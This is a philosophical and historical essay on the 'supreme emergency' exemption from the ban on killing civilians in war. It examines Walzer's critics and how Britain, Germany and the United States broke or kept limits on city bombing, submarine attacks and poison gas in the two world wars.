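On the self-defence reading, people may not kill innocents to save themselves when nobody is attacking them. Benbaji gives the example of an asteroid on course for New York, which the United States may not divert towards Libya even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. Many readers will agree, but the Libyans are no more innocent than the German children killed by British bombs, so anyone who permits the bombing and forbids the diversion needs to explain the difference. One difference is that bombing puts pressure on the people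 causing the danger, but it does so by using the victims as tools, which ordinarily makes a killing worse.

Walzer's two conditions do not exclude dangers that nobody intends, including accidents with a new technology. If his argument works in war, it probably works for these dangers too. The asteroid case is therefore a reason to doubt that the argument works in war, because few people would accept its conclusion when there is no enemy to blame.

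### What if every option is wrong?

On Orend's tragic view, a leader in a supreme emergency has no permissible option. Extreme duress may excuse what the leader does, but it can't justify it. Primoratz quotes Orend's comparison to a man who is attacked by a murderer and grabs a bystander as a shield. We would first call the man a despicable coward, but we might come to excuse him if terror had left him acting on instinct. Orend says that countries facing destruction behave in the same way.

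The comparison is weak because governments decide to bomb cities in committees, with advice and usually some time to think, not in a moment of animal terror. Primoratz remarks that if a minister behaved like a terrified animal, colleagues would exclude that minister from the discussion. He adds that the British records show people quite capable of making a culpable choice.

Orend also tells his leader what to do. He expects leaders to fight for their people's survival and gives them five rules, which Schwenkenbecher lists: they must attack civilians only as a last resort, publicly declare their intentions, appeal to other countries for help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. If every option were equally wrong, a leader who refused to attack would be doing no worse than one who attacked. Parkin uses the idea of tragedy to defend pacifism against the argument that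 the duty to prevent a massacre can outweigh the wrong of killing innocent people. Walzer replied to Orend, in a response Schwenkenbecher also quotes, that Orend had restated the paradox in less provocative language. Political leaders have a moral duty to act prudently for the people they represent, so they may still have a duty to do wrong.

Orend's view therefore changes little for a leader deciding what to do, beyond the requirements to speak publicly and ask for help, but it matters more to everyone else. Schwenkenbecher thinks that a leader who can prevent a genocide only by killing a limited number of innocent people is justified in doing so, and even obliged to. Later leaders can cite a justified act as a precedent, whereas an excuse covers only the person who was under duress. Nobody can prepare this kind of excuse in advance either, because a government that has planned for years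 to break a limit in an emergency can't then claim that terror took away its power to choose.

### Who decides that the emergency is real?

The party that judges whether there is a supreme emergency is usually the one that wants to use the exemption, and it judges in fear and with poor information. Waldron considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too, and it is hard to see why they couldn't. Limiting the exemption to real emergencies would not stop leaders who have misread the danger, because they don't know that they have.

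Bellamy notes that the Serbs in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the argument very plausible, but he points out that Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. A stricter threshold would not have excluded it, because massacre and expulsion are close to the two dangers Primoratz lists. Stephen Nathanson, whose criticism Primoratz reports, observes that many Americans would have called the period after 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, although the attacks fell far short of Walzer's threshold. He adds that supporters of Osama bin Laden probably saw the United States as a threat to everything decent in their own lives.

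The permission can also extend to lesser threats, even when nobody has misjudged the danger. *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* points out that emergencies differ by degree. If a people may kill thousands of civilians to escape wholesale massacre, it is hard to deny them a smaller exemption when they face a campaign that would kill fewer of them.

Several critics conclude that the rule should have no exceptions, even if an exception would sometimes be right. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady calls the appeal to supreme emergency too dangerous to be a "publicly available vindication". Nathanson argues that leaders will apply vague criteria to suit themselves, so an absolute rule will save more lives over time than a rule with an emergency clause. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker also judge moral rules by their consequences, but they think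 the best set of rules would include one that tells people to prevent disasters, even by breaking another rule.

Schwenkenbecher accepts that people will misuse the exemption, but says this is true of any principle and that strict conditions can reduce the risk. Primoratz adds that slippery-slope arguments get weaker as keeping the rule causes more harm. He imagines telling a people facing extermination that they must not save themselves, because others might later cite their example without good reason.

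That is a powerful reply, but Primoratz assumes that the danger is real and that attacking civilians is the only chance of stopping it. Leaders have to decide without knowing either. If, for illustration, two wars in a hundred involve a true supreme emergency, and leaders recognise both but fear makes them wrongly see an emergency in one in ten of the other wars, they will declare about twelve emergencies, and only two will be real. The rarer true emergencies are, the weaker a leader's sincere belief is as evidence of one, unless false alarms become rarer too.

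This objection is the most damaging, but it counts more against a public exception than against the idea that breaking the rule could ever be right. The law can remain absolute while philosophers admit that a leader might, in some terrible case, be right to break it. Waldron reads Walzer as not proposing to change the laws of war, which leaves room for this position. Such a leader would act without permission and would have to answer for it afterwards. Bellamy notes that leaders of states that have joined the International Criminal Court would face criminal charges for deliberately targeting civilians, whatever their reasons.

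Leaders also need some check on their own judgement before they act. Orend's requirement of a public declaration helps because, as Schwenkenbecher argues, it forces them to stop and reconsider their reasons. An appeal to other countries could bring in people who are less frightened and who might suggest an alternative that nobody had considered. Neither check is reliable in wartime, when governments keep their plans secret and outsiders have little time to respond. But if leaders avoid both when they could have used them, others have good reason to doubt that the emergency is real.

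## How did Britain abandon its limits on bombing cities?

Britain entered the Second World War with a public promise not to bomb civilians. Less than two and a half years later, its bomber crews had orders to aim at the built-up areas of German cities. Walzer built his argument around this case. The government later gave two official historians, Webster and Frankland, full access to its papers on it. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) quotes the orders and minutes in which ministers and air force commanders loosened the limit, usually with the reasons they gave at the time.

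### A promise with a condition

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, US President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments that might be drawn into the war to promise that they would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Despite this wording, the promise was conditional, because each government would make it on the understanding that all its opponents kept the same rules (Roosevelt, 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). Britain accepted the same day, and Germany also welcomed the appeal.

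The condition failed almost at once. German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1943), the record of British parliamentary debates. Britain kept to its limit anyway. Lord Lothian, the British ambassador in Washington, sent the American government a confidential summary of the orders to British commanders and insisted that the orders receive no publicity (Lothian, 1939). For months Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's bomber fleet, attacked German warships and dropped leaflets. Its first target on land, in March 1940, was a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, well away from any houses.

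Webster and Frankland call this restraint "a matter of expediency as much as of morality". Germany had more bombers, Britain needed time to build its own, and the government wanted to impress neutral countries. Some senior officers already thought that Germany's conduct in Poland had released Britain from its promise.

British leaders also decided in advance when they would loosen the limit. In October 1939 the War Cabinet approved a paper for talks with the French. Under this plan, Bomber Command would attack power stations and other industrial targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, if a German attack on France or Britain looked "like being decisive". The planners expected heavy casualties, including women and children. They therefore also wanted to wait until Germany had done something similar, such as killing many civilians while invading Belgium.

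### From railways to cities in 1940

Germany attacked the Low Countries and France on 10 May 1940. The War Cabinet hesitated for several days, during which German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and German troops broke through the French lines at Sedan. On 15 May it authorised attacks east of the Rhine, and that night 99 bombers set off for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. Fear of defeat and anger over the bombing of Rotterdam both influenced the decision, although early reports greatly exaggerated the number of deaths there.

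Britain had not yet decided to attack civilians. On 4 June the Air Staff, who planned strategy for the air force, told Bomber Command that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". But heavy daylight losses had already forced the bombers to fly mostly at night, when crews struggled to find small targets. In July Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, complained that most of the aircraft factories and depots on his list were in thinly populated districts, where bombs that missed them would hit nothing else of importance. He was treating people and buildings near a target as an advantage.

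The first bombs fell on central London on the night of 24 August, and Bomber Command retaliated against Berlin the following night. Churchill suggested spreading bombs as widely as possible over German cities, but Richard Peirse, the deputy head of the air force, told him that planned attacks on particular targets worked better. After the heavy raids on London began on 7 September, Portal proposed naming twenty German towns on the radio and bombing one of them indiscriminately each time the Germans did the same to a British town. Webster and Frankland find that civilian leaders, more than the air force, led the push to retaliate in kind.

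By 30 September the Air Ministry no longer expected an invasion soon, and it told Bomber Command so. Portal became head of the whole air force a few days later, and on 30 October the Air Staff issued a new directive. Oil plants remained the first choice of target in good conditions. On other nights crews were to attack Berlin and other towns, start fires, and then bomb the fires so that firefighters could not control them. In its draft, the Air Staff had explained that the time was "particularly opportune" for an attack on German morale because the danger of invasion was over, at least for now. The first official order for what became known as area bombing therefore came just after the most acute danger had eased, when Britain could spare its bombers from defence.

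### What the crews could hit

The Air Staff still hoped to hit smaller targets. In December 1940 Portal calculated that Bomber Command could put Germany's seventeen main synthetic oil plants out of action with about 3,400 flights over four months. He assumed that half the aircraft would attack the right plant.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that the bombing was so accurate. At his request, a civil servant named Butt examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July 1941. The Butt Report, dated 18 August, concluded that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr the figure was one in ten, and on moonless nights one in fifteen. The proportions fell by another third when Butt counted every aircraft that had set out. Even a crew that came within five miles could have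 dropped its bombs in open country. Peirse, who now led Bomber Command, found the results hard to believe, and one of his officers pointed out that the weather had been bad. Portal suspected that the exact figures might be wrong but accepted that the problem was real.

The Butt Report showed that Britain could not bomb factories reliably at night. The government could have waited for better navigation equipment or used the aircraft for something else, but the Air Staff instead looked for targets large enough to hit. In September it proposed using 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 German towns, where about 15 million people lived. Portal told Churchill this could break Germany in six months. The planners used the German raid on Coventry as their measure and assumed that six raids of that size would leave a town beyond hope of recovery.

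Churchill was sceptical. He replied that German raids had "stimulated and strengthened" the British people, and that the most Britain could expect from its own bombing was a heavy and growing annoyance to Germany. Portal answered that if the Prime Minister really believed this, Britain needed a new strategy at once. It had planned its war production around bombers and was already "deeply committed". Churchill still had doubts but kept the policy, writing on 7 October that "the only plan is to persevere".

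### The directive of February 1942

On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff told Bomber Command that its "primary object" was now the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers. The main targets were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. The next day Portal clarified that crews should aim at the built-up areas, not at targets such as the dockyards or aircraft factories. According to the documentary transcript *Area bombing*, before the war the British government would have considered such an order a breach of international law.

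Archibald Sinclair, the minister for air, had given his colleagues several reasons for attacking at that time. Attacks would add to the effect of Russian victories on German morale. The air force also wanted to make full use of Gee, a new radio navigation aid, before the Germans found a way to counter it.

Eleven days later Stafford Cripps, a new member of the War Cabinet, told Parliament that the bombing policy dated from a time when Britain was fighting alone. He said that because the Soviet Union and the United States had since joined the war, the government was reviewing the policy and would change it if circumstances warranted. The air force's representatives in Washington were alarmed and asked for an immediate statement of support for the bombers. The Air Staff reassured them that nobody could now reverse the policy without "throwing the whole war production programme out of gear".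 The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* puts the air forces' share of British war production at 40 to 50 per cent.

On 30 March, Cherwell added a further argument. He estimated that 10,000 bombers could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943, and thought this would break the people's spirit. Henry Tizard, another government scientist, replied that Britain would have closer to 7,000 bombers, that perhaps a quarter of their bombs would hit built-up areas, and that the result could not be decisive by then. Cherwell said he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to simplify the arithmetic for the Prime Minister. Tizard did not oppose area bombing in itself, but he feared that Britain would put too much into an attack too small to win the war, and lose the war elsewhere.

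Arthur Harris, who had just taken over Bomber Command, needed a success. On the night of 28 March his bombers burned much of the old port of Lübeck. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, he chose Lübeck because it was easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses. The raid killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless, and over 90 per cent of the buildings it wrecked were residential. In April four raids on Rostock destroyed 70 per cent of the old town, yet the aircraft works there returned to full production within three days. British researchers had meanwhile found that German raids reduced output in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 per cent, but neither Portal nor Harris changed his mind.

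### Hamburg, Bishop Bell and Dresden

By the summer of 1943 Bomber Command had the four-engined bombers its planners had wanted. Harris chose to destroy Hamburg, arguing that this would damage German industry and morale and so shorten the war. His crews raided the city from 24 July to 3 August and killed roughly 37,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on the night of 27 July. Germany had lost an army at Stalingrad six months earlier and was now retreating in the east.

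George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, challenged the policy in the House of Lords on 9 February 1944. He began by saying that the question troubled many people who firmly supported the Allied cause (Hansard, 1944). As Phillips (2024) explains in *Eighty years ago this week the morality and heritage politics of bombing*, Bell accepted that attacks on military targets would kill some civilians, but denied that Britain could treat the obliteration of a town as an objective in itself. He also reminded the government of its 1939 declaration, according to British Official Wireless' *Bombing of Towns*. To those who pointed to German raids, he replied that Hitler was a barbarian and that no decent person on the Allied side would "make him our pattern" (quoted in Time magazine).

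Lord Cranborne replied for the government that British raids differed from Germany's pure terror raids. In private, Portal was less comfortable about the law. He advised Churchill against announcing any raids as reprisals, partly because this would destroy "the last shreds of the cloak of legality" over British operations. Churchill wrote "I agree" on the note, which Portal's page in *Great Britain & the Holocaust* reproduces. Cartoonists mocked Bell for his speech. People had expected him to rise higher in the Church, and *George Bell rose above national interests* (Warner, 2023) links the speech to his failure to do so.

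In late January 1945, with Soviet troops advancing into Germany, Churchill pressed the Air Ministry about attacking eastern German cities. The ministry told Harris to bomb Berlin, Dresden, Leipzig and Chemnitz to add to the confusion of the evacuation from the east and hamper troop movements. On the night of 13 February, almost 800 British bombers burned the centre of Dresden, and American bombers attacked over the next two days. A commission of historians later concluded that up to 25,000 people had died.

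On 28 March 1945, Churchill questioned the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He had seen accounts of the Dresden raid, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). But the reason he gave was that the Allies would otherwise take over "an utterly ruined land" (Churchill, *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 28/3/45*, 1945). Portal objected, and told a colleague the same day that Churchill would withdraw the minute (Portal, *Minute, Charles Portal to Norman Bottomley, 28/3/45*, 1945). Churchill's new version kept the concern about ruins but left out the reference to terror (Churchill, *Minute, Winston Churchill to General Ismay, 1/4/45*, 1945). Walzer wanted Churchill to admit the wrong openly. Churchill came close to admitting it in his first minute, but that minute was secret and he withdrew it.

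### How much of the bombing came later

The table compares Bomber Command's total tonnage with the German tonnage dropped on Britain, which comes from *Appendix 7* of the British official history of civil defence. The British figures are in long tons, which are about 2 per cent heavier than metric tons.

| Year | Dropped by Bomber Command (long tons) | Dropped on Britain by German aircraft (metric tons) |
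|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 31 | 100 |
| 1940 | 13,033 | 34,870 |
| 1941 | 31,704 | 22,176 |
| 1942 | 45,561 | 3,032 |
| 1943 | 157,457 | 2,239 |
| 1944 | 525,518 | 1,963 |
| 1945 | 181,740 | 13 |

Bomber Command dropped less than 5 per cent of its bombs before the end of 1941 and about 90 per cent after the end of 1942. These totals cover every kind of target, and much of the 1944 tonnage fell on French railways and other targets connected with the Normandy landings, so the table overstates the growth in city bombing. Even so, nearly all the most destructive raids on cities came after 1942.

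The American survey estimated that Allied bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless. Later estimates of the death toll range from about 350,000 to 600,000. All these figures include victims of American bombing.

The dates also help to separate the motives. Fear of defeat best explains why Britain began bombing Germany in May 1940, and why its leaders valued bombers so highly when they had no army on the Continent. The historian Tami Biddle, in *Morality of British area bombing*, describes the reasoning as that of an "existential fight", in which Britain might not survive to restore a moral order unless it fought on Hitler's terms. She agrees that revenge also played a part. Retaliation was a strong motive in the autumn of 1940, but it cannot explain the scale of the later bombing. In 1943 Britain dropped about seventy times the tonnage that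 German aircraft dropped on Britain, although Germany added about 6,600 tons of flying bombs and rockets in the last year of the war.

Poor accuracy explains why the Air Staff chose whole towns as targets in 1941 and 1942, but it explains less well why Britain was still bombing them in late 1944, when crews had much better equipment and were successfully attacking oil plants. By then Britain had spent years building a force designed to burn cities, under a commander who believed in that strategy. Portal and the Air Staff had already used that investment as an argument in 1941 and 1942, before most of the bombers existed.

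### Did the bombing shorten the war?

Webster and Frankland consider that Bomber Command, together with the American bombers, was eventually decisive in Germany's defeat. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, dates the success to the last quarter of 1944, when the bombers undermined the sources of Germany's war power. Both verdicts cover the whole air offensive. In *BDA*, a dissertation on how the Allies assessed bomb damage, Ehlers (2005) argues that the campaigns against railways, oil and waterways were the decisive ones.

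The economic historian Adam Tooze credits the British attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 with halting the growth of German arms production, and other defenders of city bombing point to the guns and fighters that Germany kept at home to protect its towns. Critics reply that arms production began rising again and did not peak until the middle of 1944, and that German morale never collapsed, although Portal and Cherwell had predicted it would. City bombing probably shortened the war somewhat, but it is much harder to show that it did more than the same aircraft could have done against oil and transport. To justify the bombing as a response to a supreme emergency, it would also have to be shown that it was needed to prevent a disaster, not just to shorten the war.

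### The five-part test at three dates

Britain may have been in a supreme emergency in 1940, but bombing German towns was not a good answer to it. A Nazi victory over Britain in late 1940 would have been grave enough by almost anyone's standard. It is less clear that the danger was imminent. Invasion had seemed close all summer and might have become likely again in the spring, but the Air Staff ordered attacks on towns because the danger had eased. It is harder still to argue that the attacks were necessary, because the Air Staff believed that its crews could hit oil plants and even preferred those targets, so by its own beliefs it had an alternative. The Butt Report, which undermined that belief, came ten months later. The attacks also had a poor chance of success. Peirse estimated that only one aircraft in five reached its target on longer flights, and London was enduring much heavier bombing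 every night. Nobody set a date or condition for restoring the limit.

Britain could still have lost the war in February 1942, though it now had two powerful allies and no longer faced an early invasion. Singapore surrendered the day after the new directive, and German submarines were sinking ships at a terrible rate. The most pressing danger was at sea, and the navy wanted long-range bombers there. "If we lose the war at sea, we lose the war," wrote its chief, Dudley Pound. The Air Staff objected that bombers without special radar would be wasted over the ocean and that fitting it would take months. That was a reasonable objection to an immediate transfer, but it did not show that burning Lübeck would protect convoys. Tizard's figures gave good reason to doubt that area bombing would succeed in time, and the Air Staff's response to Cripps meant that the policy would continue even if the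 emergency ended.

By February 1945 Soviet troops were within fifty miles of Berlin, and the Allies were no longer in danger of defeat. The German counter-attack in the Ardennes that winter had left Allied leaders disappointed, but they feared a longer war rather than a lost one. People in Nazi camps still faced a grave and immediate disaster, and a quicker victory would save some of them. That is the best emergency argument for bombing at this date, but the reasons stated in the orders for Dresden were different, and Britain had more promising targets, such as oil plants. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that on 8 January General Eisenhower had agreed to release heavy bombers from the land battle to attack those plants. Churchill did not ask for a review that might have restored the limit until six weeks after the raid, and Germany surrendered six weeks after his request.

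## Which other wartime limits broke, and which held?

In the Second World War, Britain burned German cities but never used poison gas against Germany, although it had the gas and the aircraft to drop it, and its prime minister wanted to know whether gas would help. Germany never used gas against Britain in that war either. Across the two world wars, governments broke some limits within months or even hours and kept others through years of desperate fighting. Fear for their survival does not explain the difference very well.

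### Chlorine at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Germany, France and other powers agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The Hague rules of 1907 also banned "poison or poisoned weapons". On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over French and Algerian soldiers, who had no masks.

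Germany reinterpreted its promise so that it would not have to admit breaking it. Its defenders' two main excuses were that the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles, and that the enemy had started it. The French had already used tear gas, and only days earlier a German army bulletin had accused the British of firing gas shells. The excuse about cylinders fits the wording of the 1899 declaration, but it doesn't answer the 1907 ban on poison. The excuse about tear gas equates an irritant with a gas that kills by filling the lungs with fluid.

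Germany was not close to defeat when it turned to chlorine gas. Its armies held most of Belgium and part of northern France, and the front had barely moved since the autumn. Jeffrey Legro (1994) writes in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that German commanders were sceptical about gas but agreed to try it because its advocates said it would break the stalemate. The gas opened a gap several miles wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. Five months later the British released chlorine at Loos. Gas never broke the stalemate, though by the usual estimate it had killed about 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

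### An order prepared before Pearl Harbor

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the major naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. They reaffirmed the rule in a 1936 protocol. Following it was dangerous for submarines, which had to give up surprise and expose themselves to aircraft and other ships. The United States still had strong reasons to support the rule. It had gone to war in 1917 over Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks, and its leaders condemned the practice for the next two decades, as Holwitt, a US Navy submariner and historian, said in an interview, *Joel Ira Holwitt on "Execute Against Japan"* (2009).

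On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the US Navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The order let American submarines attack merchant ships without warning, according to HistoryNet's review of Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*.

The navy had debated unrestricted attacks months before the order, according to Doughty (2016), and the Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for them. Holwitt's research suggests that the order was not an act of anger, despite its speed, and StrategyPage's *Book Review* considers that he has demolished the idea that the navy was only reacting to Pearl Harbor. The navy's war plan against Japan, known as Orange, dated from 1906. Over many drafts, the planners had become increasingly certain that they would have to wear Japan down in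 a long naval war, according to a review of *Execute Against Japan*. Japan was an obvious target for such a strategy because it was an island country that imported its oil and raw materials.

Doughty adds that Japan attacked civilian merchant ships first. That could support a claim of reprisal, but the US Navy had settled on its policy before those attacks, so it is hard to call the policy a response to them. The United States also couldn't claim a supreme emergency, because although the attack on its fleet was a disaster, Japan had no means of conquering the country.

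The campaign began badly because American torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode on impact (Holwitt, 2009, *Execute Against Japan*). Once the navy had fixed them, its submarines sank nearly five million tons of merchant shipping and cut Japan off from much of its oil and food. This was probably the most effective breach of a limit in the war. It also made the rule very hard to enforce afterwards. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the rule. They did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States had done the same in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

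### From aircraft factories to Tokyo

American airmen entered the war believing in daylight attacks on particular factories and railways. According to their official history, the commander of the American strategic bombers in Europe repeatedly raised moral objections to bombing German civilians to break their morale. Headquarters in Washington supported him, but American crews often bombed through cloud and hit whatever lay beneath.

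The new B-29 bombers flew over Japan at great heights, where violent winds and cloud made their bombing inaccurate. In January 1945 the air force put Curtis LeMay in command, and he also got poor results from precision attacks. On the night of 9 March he sent more than 300 B-29s loaded with incendiaries to Tokyo at low altitude. They burned about sixteen square miles of the city. Most estimates of the dead range from 80,000 to 100,000, and about a million people lost their homes. By August the B-29s had burned parts of more than sixty Japanese cities.

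As in Britain, poor accuracy led commanders to choose targets too large to miss. But Britain began moving towards area bombing soon after it had faced invasion, while in March 1945 no American commander feared losing to Japan. The American commanders wanted to end the war quickly and avoid an invasion that would cost many American lives, and they were under pressure to show results from a very expensive aircraft. LeMay's defenders point out that much of Japan's war production took place in small workshops among the houses, which is a reason to expect some military benefit from burning them.

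The Americans had also prepared this option in advance. In 1943 the US Army built replicas of Japanese workers' houses in the Utah desert and tested incendiaries on them.

### The gas that nobody dropped

Many governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Several reserved the right to retaliate with them, so the protocol worked mainly as a promise not to use them first. Britain and Germany exchanged such promises again in 1939. Both still expected gas attacks, and Britain issued gas masks to its whole population.

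In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, it was ready to break its promise not to use gas first. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes official files showing that Churchill was prepared to spray gas on any German force that landed. His policy on attacking cities was stricter. On 28 September he asked for plans to retaliate against German civilians on the largest possible scale, but added, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply," as recorded in the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). The planners wanted gas bombs to make up about a quarter of the load in such raids. If Churchill meant "never begin" to cover the beaches as well, he had changed his mind since the summer. The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether he would have ordered the use of gas against it.

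In June 1943, Roosevelt said publicly that civilised opinion had outlawed poison gas and that the United States would "under no circumstances" use it unless its enemies did so first. He also threatened full and swift retaliation against any Axis country that used it.

The most serious British proposal to use gas first came a year later, when the danger of invasion had long passed. German flying bombs were hitting London, and the government expected rockets to follow. On 6 July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas. He wrote that he would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. The second condition did not concern survival. He called it absurd to consider morality. Everybody had used gas in the last war, he argued, when bombing open cities was forbidden, and now everybody bombed cities. He thought this was simply a change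 of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. He wanted the question "studied in cold blood by sensible people", according to *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). The Herald reports that he pressed for plans to drench a hundred German cities with phosgene and mustard gas.

The planners' report of 26 July left out moral considerations and concluded that starting a gas war would do Britain more harm than good. Legro adds that the chiefs, led by the air force, did not want to give up high explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven, for a weapon they trusted less. The planners did see a possible use for gas if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France. Churchill gave way but was not persuaded, and complained that he could not make headway against "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

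Accidents could also have started a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided the evidence was too weak to act on.

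The Allies were just as careful. In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. Legro reports that some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the news, and when they realized they couldn't keep the secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

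Germany faced the hardest test in 1945, when its government was about to collapse and it had large stocks of gas, including nerve agents that the Allies did not possess. Yet it used scarce transport to keep these stocks away from the advancing armies, for fear that an incident would give the Allies an excuse to use their own gas. After an accident at a depot in April contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around, the army proposed telling the Allies where the stores were, but Hitler refused. Legro cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks which his officers did not carry out, in which case the limit held at the very end because they disobeyed him.

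### Legro's comparison

Legro asked why an accident or a small violation sometimes destroys a limit and sometimes doesn't. He compared three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. All three seemed militarily useful, and when war broke out Britain and Germany wanted restraint in all of them. Legro argues that differences in what was at stake can't explain the different outcomes, because all three cases come from the same war. The danger to each country changed a great deal between 1939 and 1945, which weakens this argument somewhat, but the comparison still works at a single date. In the autumn of 1940, Britain faced the same danger when its leaders considered gas as when they considered incendiaries, and it loosened only the limit on bombing.

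His own explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. If a forbidden method fits those beliefs, officers will plan for it and treat the enemy's mistakes as provocations. If it doesn't, they will neglect it, play down violations and look for innocent explanations.

On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered restraint because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and did not want to provoke the United States. The evening was clear, and the captain came close enough to see that the ship carried no guns. But Dönitz had trained his crews to attack merchant shipping aggressively, and they received instructions on the rules only on the eve of war. The British navy, by contrast, focused on battleships and expected its submarines to scout and sometimes attack warships.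 In its first submarine accident, a British submarine sank another, the *Oxley*. In December the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop it, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the captain could lawfully have torpedoed it.

Legro finds the same contrast in air warfare. Germany's air force mainly supported its army and did not retaliate for the first British raids on German towns. Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, and it retaliated within a day of an accidental raid on London.

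Legro scores seven such episodes against four theories. His own theory, based on military culture, predicts all seven correctly. The theory that all armed services tend to escalate gets three right. Two others, based on the confusion of battle and the fear of being struck first, get two right out of the six episodes in which they make a clear prediction. The result is impressive, but Legro also chose the episodes and judged what each theory predicted.

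### Fear of retaliation, or something else?

The simplest explanation for the absence of gas, offered in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, is that each side feared retaliation. Some of the best evidence comes from places where the victims could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and by 1942 Britain had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using it in China. The United States likewise burned Tokyo when Japan had no bombers that could reach American cities.

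Fear of retaliation explains less about Britain, which bombed German cities knowing that Germany would retaliate against London. It also doesn't explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate. Legro notes that the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some on the Allied side considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, conclude that deterrence alone cannot explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons.

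Lack of preparation may partly explain why neither side started a gas war in the early years, but by 1944 both had large stocks, and the Allies were shipping gas bombs to Italy. In other cases, countries went ahead despite being unprepared. Germany improvised its gas attack at Ypres with industrial cylinders, and the United States began unrestricted submarine warfare with torpedoes that often failed. The lack of preparation also needs explaining. Legro argues that British officers neglected gas because they disliked it for complicating the battlefield, letting civilian chemists interfere and belonging to a technical branch that the army looked down on.

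Military culture explains the cases for which Legro developed the theory better than it explains others. German officers disliked gas in 1915 but used it anyway. Legro writes that the US Navy ignored the submarine between the wars despite its potential value against Japan, yet the navy dropped the rules limiting submarine warfare in an afternoon. American airmen favoured precision bombing but later firebombed Tokyo. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that the navy had long planned to wear Japan down at sea, and that the airmen had always believed bombing could win wars. But if we can find support in a service's culture for whatever it went on to do, the theory no longer predicts anything.

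Richard Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, puts more weight on moral stigma. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he says people became used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to those of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies left gas unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. The stigma was still powerful in 2013. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that a chemical attack in Syria moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

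Stigma alone can't explain why the limit on gas held, because in the 1930s people also condemned the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, and those limits broke. The British planners of 1944 gave no moral reasons against using gas, and Churchill mocked moral objections. Yet he counted the "parsons" among the people he couldn't defeat. Stigma may also have kept ambitious officers and money away from gas much earlier, so that Churchill had hardly any senior enthusiasts to call on when he asked for advice in 1944. If so, Price's and Legro's explanations partly overlap.

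The limit on gas may also have held because any use would have been an unmistakable first, and someone very senior would have had to order it. An air force can move from bombing factories to bombing cities in small steps, each of which looks like a minor adjustment.

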